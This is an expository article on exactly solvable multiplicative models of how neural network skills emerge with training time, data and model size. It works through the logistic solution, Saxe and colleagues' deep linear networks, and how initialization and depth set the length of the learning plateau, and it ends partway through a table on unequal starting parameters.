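# Exactly solvable multiplicative models of how skills emerge with training time, data and model size

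## Skills, gradient descent and the claim of emergence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Progress is often uneven. A network can train for thousands of steps with almost no improvement on a task, then learn it quickly. Multiplicative models are small mathematical models of this pattern. They give each skill, meaning each separate function the network could learn, a strength equal to the product of two or more parameters. During training, this product stays near zero for a long time (the plateau) and then rises quickly. The whole curve has an exact formula, but nobody can write down such a formula for a full-sized network.

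The most developed model of this kind comes from Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly in Oxford. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, they derived when each skill should appear as training time, training data or model size increases, and compared these predictions with small trained networks. They call the sudden appearance of a skill "emergence", a word other researchers use for several different observations.

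### Emergence along three axes

Under the standard definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) by Wei, Tay and colleagues, a language model's ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Each point on the graph is a different model at the end of its training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this definition, along with the objection that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers.

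Three-digit addition is a much-cited case. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. Most of the rise therefore happens between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold range, and the figures don't show whether it is gradual or sudden within that range. Another example in Wei and colleagues is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, two large models of the time, did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers had suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but PaLM, a model of broadly similar design with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

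"Scale" in that work means the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. The two give curves of similar shape because most model families increased both together. Wei and colleagues did not plot dataset size because many families trained models of every size on the same number of examples. They also warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better data may lower it.

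Jumps over training time are a different observation, because here researchers follow one network throughout training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an early example in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their ability to use earlier text changed sharply within a short window of training, and no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the "point of emergence" as the first training step at which the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) is correct. The researchers applied this definition to Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten runs per size, each with different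 random starting values. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some runs of smaller models never did. The step at which runs succeeded varied, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

That last result connects training time and model size. Suppose models of every size learn a task abruptly, but smaller models learn it later, and researchers test them all at the same final training step. The models that are too small to have learned the task by then will fail it, so a graph of performance against model size will show a threshold. An abrupt improvement during training can therefore produce an apparent jump in performance with model size, though such jumps may also have other causes.

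Researchers vary data in at least three ways. Some change the number of training examples. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that small language models generalise beyond their training examples only once the dataset passes a critical size, although the change was smoother on language data than the word "critical" suggests. Others hold the length of training constant and vary the mixture. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained every model on 32 billion tokens. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. A third approach varies how many different problems the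 data contains. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), a transformer trained on up to about 64 regression problems could not solve new ones, whereas one trained on many more could. In multiplicative models, the total number of examples and the share that exercises a given skill are separate quantities with different effects.

Some researchers object to the word "emergence". *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) criticizes the use of one label for distinct mechanisms of sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues go further, pointing out that emergence in complexity science does not require abruptness. Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules because a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, are enough to predict how the fluid behaves. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term for cases where something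 comparable happens inside a network. Multiplicative models are of little help in identifying such cases because they address the narrower question of when skills appear and how abruptly.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for why skills emerge when they do. A solvable model is attractive here because it predicts the training time, number of examples and network size at which each skill should appear, and anyone can test those predictions by training a network.

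### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Nam and colleagues use the mean squared error, which averages the squared gap between the correct answer y(x) and the network's output f(x) over all inputs x:

L = ½ · average of (y(x) − f(x))²

The factor ½ is there only to simplify the derivatives. Language models normally train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises assigning low probability to the correct token. Nam and colleagues chose squared error because it keeps the equations tractable.

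Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one operation. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter θ and moves the parameter a short way downhill:

new θ = old θ − η · dL/dθ

The number η is the learning rate. A small η means short steps and slow training, while a large one risks overshooting. Exact solutions are hard to get for a sequence of separate steps, so theorists shrink the steps. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) gives the precise definition: gradient flow at time t is the limit, as η goes to zero, of the point that gradient descent reaches after t/η steps. The jerky path becomes a smooth one, and a differential equation describes it:

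dθ/dt = −dL/dθ

Nam and colleagues instead count time T in training steps, which puts the learning rate η back on the right-hand side: dθ/dT = −η · dL/dθ. Doubling the learning rate then halves the number of steps needed to reach any given point in the solution.

Real training uses finite steps, so the gradient flow approximation could fail. It held up fairly well for small networks in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), where networks learned to classify handwritten digits at several step sizes. Reducing the step size below an ordinary value changed their paths only slightly. In the experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, gradient descent tracks the flow closely for many networks until the sharpness of the loss (its curvature in the most steeply curved direction) reaches 2/η. Soon afterwards it becomes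 unstable and leaves the smooth path. Gradient flow also leaves out the noise present in nearly all practical training, which computes each step on a random batch of examples.

### Exponential and sigmoid growth

The simplest case is a skill whose strength is a single parameter w. Let S be the target strength, the value at which the network has fully learned the skill, and let p be the skill frequency, the fraction of training examples that exercise it. The skill contributes ½p(S − w)² to the loss, and gradient flow gives

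dw/dT = ηp(S − w), so that w = S(1 − e^(−ηpT)) if w starts at zero.

The speed of growth is proportional to the remaining distance to the limit, so growth is fastest at the start and the curve approaches the limit exponentially. There is no plateau, however rare the skill is. A small p stretches the curve without changing its shape.

A sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve arises when the speed depends on the current value as well as on the remaining distance. The standard example is the logistic curve, where the speed is proportional to R(S − R). Here R is the strength and S − R is the remaining distance. The speed is tiny when R is tiny, rises until R reaches S/2, and then falls. Two multiplied parameters give this kind of curve because the slope for each parameter contains the other as a factor.

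With both rate constants set to 1, the exponential curve, starting from zero, reaches 5% of its limit after 0.05 units of time and 95% after 3.0. A logistic curve that starts at 0.1% of its limit reaches 5% after 4.0 units and 95% after 9.9. The logistic curve is therefore below 5%, where an observer would see almost nothing, for two fifths of the time it takes to reach 95%. For the exponential, that fraction is less than a fiftieth.

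The difference between the linear and multiplicative models is greater with several skills. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) plot the two cases side by side in *Position*, a paper that argues for studying solvable models first. In the linear model, which has one parameter per skill, all skills start growing at once and differ only in speed. In the multiplicative model, skills grow one after another, and one can be almost complete before the next has visibly started.

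### The multitask sparse parity task

To test such predictions, researchers need data with known skills. Nam and colleagues use a dataset from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). Michaud and colleagues conjectured that networks learn in discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks should acquire the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which quanta are needed for prediction should follow a power law. A smooth fall in the total loss would then be an average over many small jumps. They built the dataset as a proof of concept. With 500 subtasks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at its own time, while the overall loss declined smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that, for a related dataset, the drop in the total loss was 22.6 times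 as broad as the median drop for a single task. The quantization model assumes that quanta are all-or-nothing, whereas Nam and colleagues set out to derive the abruptness from the training equations.

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. In sparse parity, the answer depends on only a few of the bits, and the network must learn which ones from inputs and answers alone. In the multitask version, each input consists of control bits followed by n_b skill bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the skill. The skill bits are random, and the answer is the parity of m of them, at positions fixed for each skill.

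The examples below are a miniature version with three skills, eight skill bits and m = 3. The answer is +S for an even count and −S for an odd count.

| Control bits | Skill bits | Hidden positions | Bits found there | Answer | g_1 | g_2 | g_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 01101001 | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 0 | +S | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10110010 | 2, 5, 7 | 0, 0, 1 | −S | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 01101001 | 1, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 1 | −S | 0 | −1 | 0 |
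| 001 | 10010101 | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 1 | +S | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The string 01101001 appears twice with opposite answers because the control bits differ. Partial knowledge doesn't help with parity, since someone who knows two of the three hidden positions still has an even chance of being wrong. Nam and colleagues use five skills with m = 3 and n_b = 32 in most of their experiments, so each skill has 4,960 possible sets of positions.

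Some skills come up far more often than others. The frequency of the k-th most common one is

p_k = A · k^(−(α+1))

where α sets how steeply the frequencies fall and A makes them add up to 1. With five skills and α = 0.6, a setting from the main experiments, the shares are about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5%.

### Skill functions and skill strength

The last three columns of the table show the skill functions. The function g_k equals +1 or −1, according to the parity, on inputs whose control bits correspond to skill k, and 0 on all other inputs. Only one of the functions is nonzero on any given input, so the correct answer for every input is S times the sum of the g_k.

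The skill strength R_k measures how much of g_k is present in a network's output. To compute it, take inputs that belong to skill k, multiply the output f(x) by g_k(x), and average over all possible skill bits:

R_k = average of g_k(x) · f(x) over the inputs of skill k

A network whose output does not depend on the skill bits has R_k = 0, because g_k is positive as often as it is negative. A network that outputs exactly S · g_k(x) has R_k = S. Strength differs from accuracy. A network whose output has the correct sign on every input but a magnitude of 0.05 · S has only 5% of the target strength, though it would score 100% on a test of sign alone.

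In the multiplicative model, the output is a sum of skill functions g_k, each multiplied by a coefficient R_k, the skill's strength. The loss on skill k is ½(S − R_k)², so for a fixed S it depends only on R_k. A trained network's output can also contain patterns other than the g_k, which add to its loss without changing R_k. R_k can still be measured in such a network. Nam and colleagues plot R_k/S for the model and the network on the same graphs, against training time T, the number of training examples D, and size N, which for the network is the number of units in its hidden layer. They define a skill's onset time as the training time at which R_k/S reaches 5%.

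## Solving the model with two multiplied parameters

In the multiplicative model, each skill has two parameters, a and b, and its strength R is their product ab. No two skill functions are nonzero on the same input, so the loss is a sum with one term per skill, and each parameter appears in only one term. This lets Nam and colleagues solve the model one skill at a time.

### From the loss to an equation for R

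On inputs that exercise the skill, the loss is ½(S − R)², with R = ab. These inputs make up a fraction p of the training examples, so the skill's term in the total loss is

(p/2)(S − ab)²

To find the slope with respect to a, treat b as a constant. The derivative is −p·b·(S − ab). Gradient flow multiplies this by −η, and the same steps with a and b exchanged give the second equation:

da/dT = ηp · b · (S − ab)

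db/dT = ηp · a · (S − ab)

In a model with one parameter per skill, the parameter's speed depends only on the remaining distance to the target. Here, each parameter's speed is also multiplied by the other parameter, because a and b affect the output only through their product ab. If b is 0.01, raising a by 1 raises the product by only 0.01. The loss is then almost flat in the a direction, so gradient descent barely changes a. The same is true of b when a is small, so both grow slowly when both are small. But as either grows, the loss becomes steeper in the other's direction, and both speed up until the remaining distance S − ab becomes small and slows them down.

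These are two equations for two unknowns, and the aim is a single equation for R. A relation between a and b makes this possible. Multiply the first equation by a and the second by b. The right-hand sides are now identical, so a·da/dT = b·db/dT. The left side is half the rate of change of a², and the right side is half the rate of change of b². It follows that

d(a² − b²)/dT = 0

The difference a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training, so the parameters follow a hyperbola on a graph of b against a. The difference is conserved because of a symmetry in the loss. Doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged, so the loss has no slope in the direction that grows one parameter and shrinks the other by the same proportion, and gradient flow never moves that way.

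Nam and colleagues assume that a and b start out equal, with a product between 0 and S. Then a² − b² is zero at the start and remains zero, so for positive parameters a = b at all times. (Slightly unequal starts change the curve only a little.) The product rule of calculus now gives the speed of R:

dR/dT = b · da/dT + a · db/dT = ηp(a² + b²)(S − R)

With a = b, the sum a² + b² equals 2ab, which is 2R. This leaves

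dR/dT = 2ηpR(S − R)

This is the logistic equation. The factor 2 is there because both parameters move.

### Solving the equation

Move everything that contains R to one side:

dR / (R(S − R)) = 2ηp · dT

The fraction 1/(R(S − R)) equals (1/S)·(1/R + 1/(S − R)), and both parts have logarithms as integrals. Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

ln(R/(S − R)) = 2ηpST − c, where c = ln(S/R(0) − 1)

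The starting constant c comes from setting T = 0. Solving for R gives the central result:

R/S = 1/(1 + e^(c − 2ηpST))

In the logarithmic form, R/(S − R) is the ratio of the strength already gained to the strength still missing. Its logarithm rises at the constant rate 2ηpS throughout training, so the plateau and the rapid rise are one steady process on this scale.

On the ordinary scale, R grows in two phases. While R is much smaller than S, the factor S − R is nearly constant, so the equation is close to dR/dT = 2ηpS·R. R then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, but remains tiny for many doublings. Near the end, R is nearly constant, and the gap S − R shrinks exponentially at the same rate, 2ηpS. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint at T = c/(2ηpS), where the exponent is zero.

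The solution requires a and b to start above zero. If both are zero, their gradients are also zero and neither ever changes. This fixed point is unstable because two small positive parameters will grow away from it.

The linear model's solution, in the same notation, is

R/S = 1 − e^(−ηpT)

The linear model's curve has no starting constant, and the target S does not appear in its exponent. Doubling S therefore doubles the curve's height at every moment but leaves the timing unchanged. In the multiplicative model, a larger target makes a and b grow faster relative to their current size, because the remaining distance multiplies both their speeds. Doubling S therefore nearly halves the time to the midpoint, but not exactly, because c increases slightly.

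### A worked example

If S = 1, ηp = 1, and a and b both start at 0.1, then R(0) = 0.01 and the starting constant is c = ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The midpoint comes at T = 4.6/2 = 2.3. Setting ηp = 1 only fixes the unit of time. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a skill that occurs in a fifth of the examples, ηp would be 0.01, so each unit in the table would be 100 training steps and the midpoint would come at about step 230.

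| Time T | a = b | R = ab | Speed of R | R, linear model | Speed, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.069 | 0.129 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.280 | 0.777 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.355 | 0.458 | 0.865 | 0.135 |
| 2.3 | 0.71 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.803 | 0.316 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
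| 4 | 0.98 | 0.968 | 0.062 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.009 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At T = 0 both models are almost the full distance from the target, but the linear model moves about fifty times as fast. Its parameter has a speed of 1. In the multiplicative model, each parameter has a speed of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and its effect on the output R is multiplied by the other parameter, which is also 0.1. The small factor therefore enters twice, and adding the two parameters' contributions gives R a speed of 2 × 0.1 × 0.099 ≈ 0.02.

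The multiplicative model reaches its onset, 5% of the target strength, at T = 0.83, while the linear model reaches 5% at T = 0.05. By T = 1, the linear model is past 63% and the multiplicative model is at 7%. Most of the multiplicative model's progress comes between T = 1.5 and T = 3, when R rises from 17% to 80%. Growth at the initial exponential rate would give R = 0.074 at T = 1, which is close to the true value. At T = 2 it would give 0.55, but the true value is 0.36 because saturation has slowed the growth.

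The multiplicative model overtakes the linear one at about T = 4.6. When a and b are both close to 1, neither reduces the other's gradient any longer, and both help close the gap, whereas the linear model has only one parameter. With S = 1, the gap therefore shrinks twice as fast as in the linear model. The delay occurs entirely early in training, when the parameters are small.

The skill's loss also has a plateau, but the loss falls slightly earlier than R rises because it depends on the square of the gap. It reaches half its initial value at T = 1.9, when R is only 0.30, and about a quarter by the midpoint of R. A researcher who uses the loss curve to time learning will therefore place it somewhat earlier than one who measures skill strength.

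### The same curve in deep linear networks

The solution is older than its use as a model of emergence. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, a study of why simulated neural networks so often show long plateaus followed by rapid, stage-like improvement. They worked with deep linear networks. An ordinary network passes the signal through a nonlinear function at each layer. Without those functions, a network with one hidden layer only multiplies its input by two matrices of weights:

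output = W₂W₁x

Replacing the two matrices with their product gives the same outputs, so the extra layer does not let the network represent anything new. It does change training, because gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately and their entries multiply each other. A deep linear network is called linear because its outputs are linear in its inputs. It is nonlinear in its parameters, unlike the linear model in the table above.

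The equations for such a network generally have no simple solution, because each weight's gradient depends on many other weights. Saxe and colleagues made two assumptions that separate the equations into independent pairs.

They first assumed whitened inputs, meaning the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs then contains everything the network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, with a strength s called its singular value.

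A small example shows what this achieves. Suppose that the network has two inputs and two outputs, and that the correct outputs are

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Each output depends on both inputs, but the equations can be separated by adding and subtracting them. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting the second from the first gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum of the outputs therefore depends only on the sum of the inputs, with strength 3, and the difference between the outputs depends only on the difference between the inputs, with strength 1. These two relationships are the modes, and their strengths are two separate targets that replace the four numbers of the original matrix.

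The network must still keep the modes separate in its hidden layer. Each mode has one set of weights from the input pattern to the hidden units and another from the hidden units to the output pattern. Saxe and colleagues found two kinds of term in the gradients. Cooperative terms connect a mode's two sets of weights, making them grow and point in the same direction. Competitive terms arise when different modes use overlapping combinations of hidden units, and they push those modes apart.

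This is where the second assumption, an aligned start, comes in. Saxe and colleagues gave each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of all the others, and made both of its sets of weights point that way. The overlaps are then zero, so the competitive terms vanish, and nothing in the remaining equations can bring them back. All that can change is the length of each set of weights. If a and b are the two lengths for a mode of strength s, they obey

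da/dT = ηb(s − ab), db/dT = ηa(s − ab)

Apart from the factor p, these are the equations for a single skill, with s as the target. Saxe and colleagues used Noether's theorem to derive the conserved quantity a² − b² from the scaling symmetry. They then set a = b and obtained the logistic curve. In the example above, with η = 1 and both products starting at 0.01, the sum mode reaches its midpoint at T = 0.95 and the difference mode at T = 2.3.

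Fukumizu found exact solutions for networks with one hidden layer in 1998. Their initial conditions partly overlap with those covered by Saxe and colleagues' solutions. Saxe and colleagues' method makes the time scale of each mode easier to see, and it extends to more than two layers.

### How restrictive the assumptions are

Whitening is a common way to prepare data, and Saxe and colleagues partly relaxed this requirement. The inputs may have unequal variances and correlations as long as their main axes of variation coincide with the input patterns of the modes. Requiring an aligned start is more restrictive, because networks normally start from random weights and a researcher would have to know the modes before training to align the weights exactly.

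Saxe and colleagues therefore tested the formula on networks that started from small random weights. The training set had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. A branching process generated the features, so closely related items shared many of them. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and a network whose hidden units used a nonlinear function, tanh. The simulated modes reached half strength later than the formula predicts, which Saxe and colleagues attributed to competition between modes and to the nonlinearity. They warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depended on the problem. Tanh is nearly linear for small signals, so a network with small weights behaves almost like a linear one at first and less like one later.

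*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys later theory that helps explain why small random starts come close to the ideal case. When all the weights start near zero, the conserved differences between layers are also near zero, so the layers have to grow nearly in step. Their main directions normally line up too. Such networks learn one mode after another, and the loss drops sharply between nearly flat stretches. Networks that start far from zero learn all the modes at once, and faster. The plateau in the logistic curve therefore depends on a small start as well as on the product of the two parameters.

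In Nam and colleagues' multiplicative model, the skill functions never overlap and each has its own pair of parameters. The skills are therefore separate by construction, and the model needs neither whitening nor an aligned start. As in linear networks, a higher correlation makes learning faster. The exponent in Saxe and colleagues' solution contains s, the correlation between an input pattern and its output pattern, while the exponent in the multiplicative model contains pS, the correlation between a skill function and the correct answer over all training examples. A rare skill has a low correlation and grows slowly, though it still ends at the full strength S.

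### The dynamical feedback principle

In a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Nam and colleagues argue that a single mechanism explains several puzzling behaviours of neural networks. Under this mechanism, which they call the dynamical feedback principle, the size of the parameters in one layer sets how fast the parameters in the other layers change. They study it in "layerwise linear models", two-layer models whose output is linear in the parameters of either layer when the other layer is held constant. The class includes two-layer linear networks. It also includes the multiplicative model, because the definition allows the functions of the input to be arbitrarily nonlinear.

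Emergence is the case where the parameters start small and equal and feedback acts at full strength. Nam and colleagues use the conserved quantity to explain another behaviour, neural collapse. In a trained image classifier, the signals in the last hidden layer often shrink to about one direction per class, even though the layer has room for many more. For two weight matrices, the counterpart of a² − b² is the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂W₂ᵀ (with the matrices in the order they act on the input, and ᵀ for the transpose), which is nearly zero when the weights start small. The two matrices must then have the same number of independent directions. The second matrix needs only as many directions as there are classes to produce the labels, so the first ends up with no more than that.

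The position paper also covers weak feedback. If a is very large and b very small, the gradient of a contains the small factor b, so a hardly moves, and b learns almost as it would in a linear model. Something similar happens when the initial weights are large compared with the target, since training can then finish before any weight has changed much. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call training with substantial feedback the rich regime. Nam and colleagues use the distinction to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it answers new ones correctly. On their account, the network first memorises in the lazy regime and generalises only after it enters the rich one. They cite experiments with a small network on handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer on modular addition. In both, scaling down the network's output, which moves it out of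 the lazy regime, removed the delay.

Grokking is the best supported of these applications because the experimenters changed the key quantity in the theory and the delay disappeared. The paper describes its argument about neural collapse as not rigorous, and the argument accounts for a pattern that researchers already knew.

Based on these cases, Nam and colleagues recommend that theorists study the layered product structure first, and turn to nonlinear activation functions only after fully exploring its limits. They consider the objection that practical networks depend on those functions and that some phenomena may be impossible to explain without them. They reply that researchers once linked grokking to the complexity of algorithmic datasets, but a much simpler model turned out to be enough. That is a good reason to try the simple model early, but it doesn't show which other phenomena the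 model can explain.

There seems to be no published rebuttal. The closest reply is a broadly sympathetic passage in a 2026 paper by Simon, Kunin and colleagues. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites the position paper for the claim that deep linear networks keep many of the characteristic behaviours of deep learning, and compares solvable models of this kind to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. It also describes the opposite simplification, a network that is nonlinear in its inputs but linear in its parameters. Such a network trains like the linear model in the table, and any architecture approaches this behaviour in suitable limits, for example when its layers become extremely wide under a standard choice of starting weights. But the network's internal representation of the data then hardly changes during training, so it cannot learn new features.

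Simon and colleagues differ from the position paper mainly in emphasis. They already treat solvable models that are nonlinear in both the inputs and the parameters as an important frontier. They list more than half a dozen lines of work on such models, including models of attention and of modular arithmetic. Each line of work captures one part of nonlinear learning, but they see no unified framework yet.

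## What sets the length of the plateau

In the two-parameter solution, a skill reaches half its target strength at the midpoint time T = c/(2ηpS). The learning rate η and the skill frequency p only stretch or compress the time axis. The plateau's length otherwise depends on how small and how unequal the parameters are before training, and on how many of them multiply together.

### Starting size with two parameters

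The starting constant c is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which R still has to grow. The onset, at 5% of S, comes ln 19/(2ηpS) before the midpoint, and the skill reaches 95% the same interval after it. Neither interval depends on R(0), so a smaller start delays the rise without changing its duration. With S = 1 and ηp = 1:

| Both parameters start at | R(0) | Onset (5%) | Midpoint | 95% |
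|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 |

Each tenfold cut in both parameters' starting values adds 2.3 units of time to the plateau, while the rise from 5% to 95% always takes 2.9. The plateau's length depends only weakly on these starting values. Both parameters would have to start at about 10⁻¹⁰ to delay the midpoint to 23, ten times its value in the first row. The same rise still looks more abrupt after a longer plateau. The plateau takes up about a fifth of the time to 95% in the first row and about two thirds in the last.

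### More than two parameters

Saxe and colleagues extended their solution to networks with any number of layers. For a single skill, this means that the strength R is a product of L parameters, where L is the depth. The gradient for one parameter now contains the product of all the others. The difference between the squares of any two parameters stays constant, as it did for a and b, so parameters that start equal remain equal. If a is their common value, then R = a^L and each parameter obeys

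da/dT = ηp · a^(L−1) · (S − R)

All L parameters contribute to the growth of R, and each contribution is a^(L−1) times the speed of a. Adding them up gives

dR/dT = L · ηp · a^(2L−2) · (S − R) = L · ηp · R^(2−2/L) · (S − R)

Setting L = 1 gives the linear model, and L = 2 gives the logistic equation. As L increases from 3, the power of R rises from 4/3 towards 2, so a small R slows its own growth more.

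While R is much smaller than S, the equation for one parameter is close to da/dT = ηpS · a^(L−1). With two parameters (L = 2), a grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, however small it is. With three, the percentage is proportional to a, so a parameter at 0.01 takes ten times as long to double as one at 0.1, and with four it takes a hundred times as long.

For L above 2, the early equation has a simple solution. The quantity a^−(L−2) falls at the constant rate (L−2)ηpS, and it reaches zero at

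T ≈ a₀^−(L−2) / ((L−2) · ηp · S)

where a₀ is the starting value of each parameter. At that moment the approximate solution becomes infinite. In the full equation the factor S − R stops the growth, and the formula gives a good estimate of when the skill takes off. This is the leading-order escape time. It is a power of a₀, whereas the two-parameter time contains only a logarithm. The next table uses S = ηp = 1 again, with the exact midpoint for L = 2 and the escape formula for the other rows.

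| Depth L | Each parameter starts at 0.1 | Each parameter starts at 0.01 | Product starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 12.5 million | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 |

Integrating the full equation puts the midpoints slightly earlier. From a start of 0.1, they come at 9.1 units for three parameters and 49.7 for four. The time taken to rise from 5% to 95% hardly depends on depth, at 2.9 units for two or three parameters and 2.7 for four. Four parameters that start at 0.01 therefore give a plateau of nearly 5,000 units followed by a rise of less than 3, which would look like a vertical step on a graph of the whole run.

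The shape of the loss near zero explains the change from a logarithm to a power. With two parameters, the loss is flat at a = b = 0 but curves downwards in the direction where both grow together, which produces exponential escape. With three or more, every second derivative at the origin is zero, and the loss starts to fall only at third order or higher. Wendin and Altafini call a point with no downward curvature a non-strict saddle, and note that it can slow training enough that someone stops the run too early.

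### Depth with the starting product held fixed

Depth has almost no effect in the last column of the table, which uses the same equations but starts the product at 0.01 whatever the depth. Deeper models therefore begin with larger parameters (0.1 each for two layers, 0.22 for three and 0.63 for ten). How much depth lengthens the plateau depends on what is held constant as layers are added. Adding layers with the same small weights makes the starting product smaller each time, which causes most of the huge delay.

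With a fixed product, very deep models are even faster. The escape formula gives 0.93 units for L = 100, and Saxe and colleagues found that the learning time tends to zero as depth goes to infinity. They point out that this result depends on gradient flow taking infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, and the same small change to all L parameters changes the product about L times as much as a change to one. The curvature of the loss near the solution grows in proportion to L, and the largest stable learning rate shrinks accordingly.

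Suppose η is proportional to 1/L and equals the earlier value at L = 2. With a starting product of 0.01, the midpoint comes at 2.3 for two parameters, 25 for ten and 48 for a hundred, and it approaches 51 as depth grows. Saxe and colleagues correctly describe this delay as finite, but it can be large. The limit is inversely proportional to the starting product, so it is about 500 for a starting product of 0.001.

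They tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of units. All the modes (the independent input-output patterns) started aligned with the task at a strength of 0.001, and they chose the best of twenty learning rates for each depth. As depth increased, the number of steps needed for nearly complete learning levelled off, and the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the depth. The step counts leave out the extra computation that each step takes in a deeper network.

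### Starts that make learning time independent of depth

The delay disappears if the starting product is close to 1 at every depth. Saxe and colleagues achieved this in linear networks by making each layer's starting weights a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching or shrinking it. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a signal keeps its size through any number of layers. On MNIST, the learning time of these networks did not grow with depth.

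At the time, people more commonly drew every weight independently, at a scale that preserves the length of a typical signal on average. Networks initialized this way took longer to learn as depth increased. Although length is preserved on average, after many layers the combined matrix stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks most of the others almost to nothing, so error signals in the shrunken directions barely reach the early layers. The difference in learning time was modest at around six layers, the depth people then used in applications.

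This result is consistent with the power law, which applies when small factors cause a plateau. Orthogonal initialization removes those factors.

Nonlinear networks keep only part of the advantage. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculates how much a deep network stretches small changes in its input at the start of training. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, so about half of them pass no signal at any given time. As a result, the stretching factors spread out more with depth, even when the weights are orthogonal. Units with an S-shaped response, such as tanh, can avoid this, but only with orthogonal weights and signals small enough to stay in the nearly linear part of the curve.

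Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The number of steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew as the square root of depth. At 200 layers, the best of these networks learned orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. So linear networks learn at a speed that doesn't depend on depth, and some nonlinear ones come fairly close.

### Unequal parameters

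The calculations so far assume equal starts. For two parameters, the general case is nearly as simple. The speed of R before setting a = b was

dR/dT = ηp · (a² + b²) · (S − R)

Write λ for the conserved difference a² − b². Squaring the sum gives (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b² = λ² + 4R², so

dR/dT = ηp · √(λ² + 4R²) · (S − R)

If λ is zero, the square root equals 2R and the equation reduces to the logistic equation. If |λ| is much larger than 2S, the square root stays close to |λ| throughout, so R approaches S exponentially, as in the linear model but with the rate multiplied by |λ|. For values of |λ| in between, R grows at least as fast as ηp|λ|(S − R), however small R is.

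The four starts below all have the same product, 0.01, with S = ηp = 1.

| a | b | a² + b² at the start | a² + b² at the end | Onset | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
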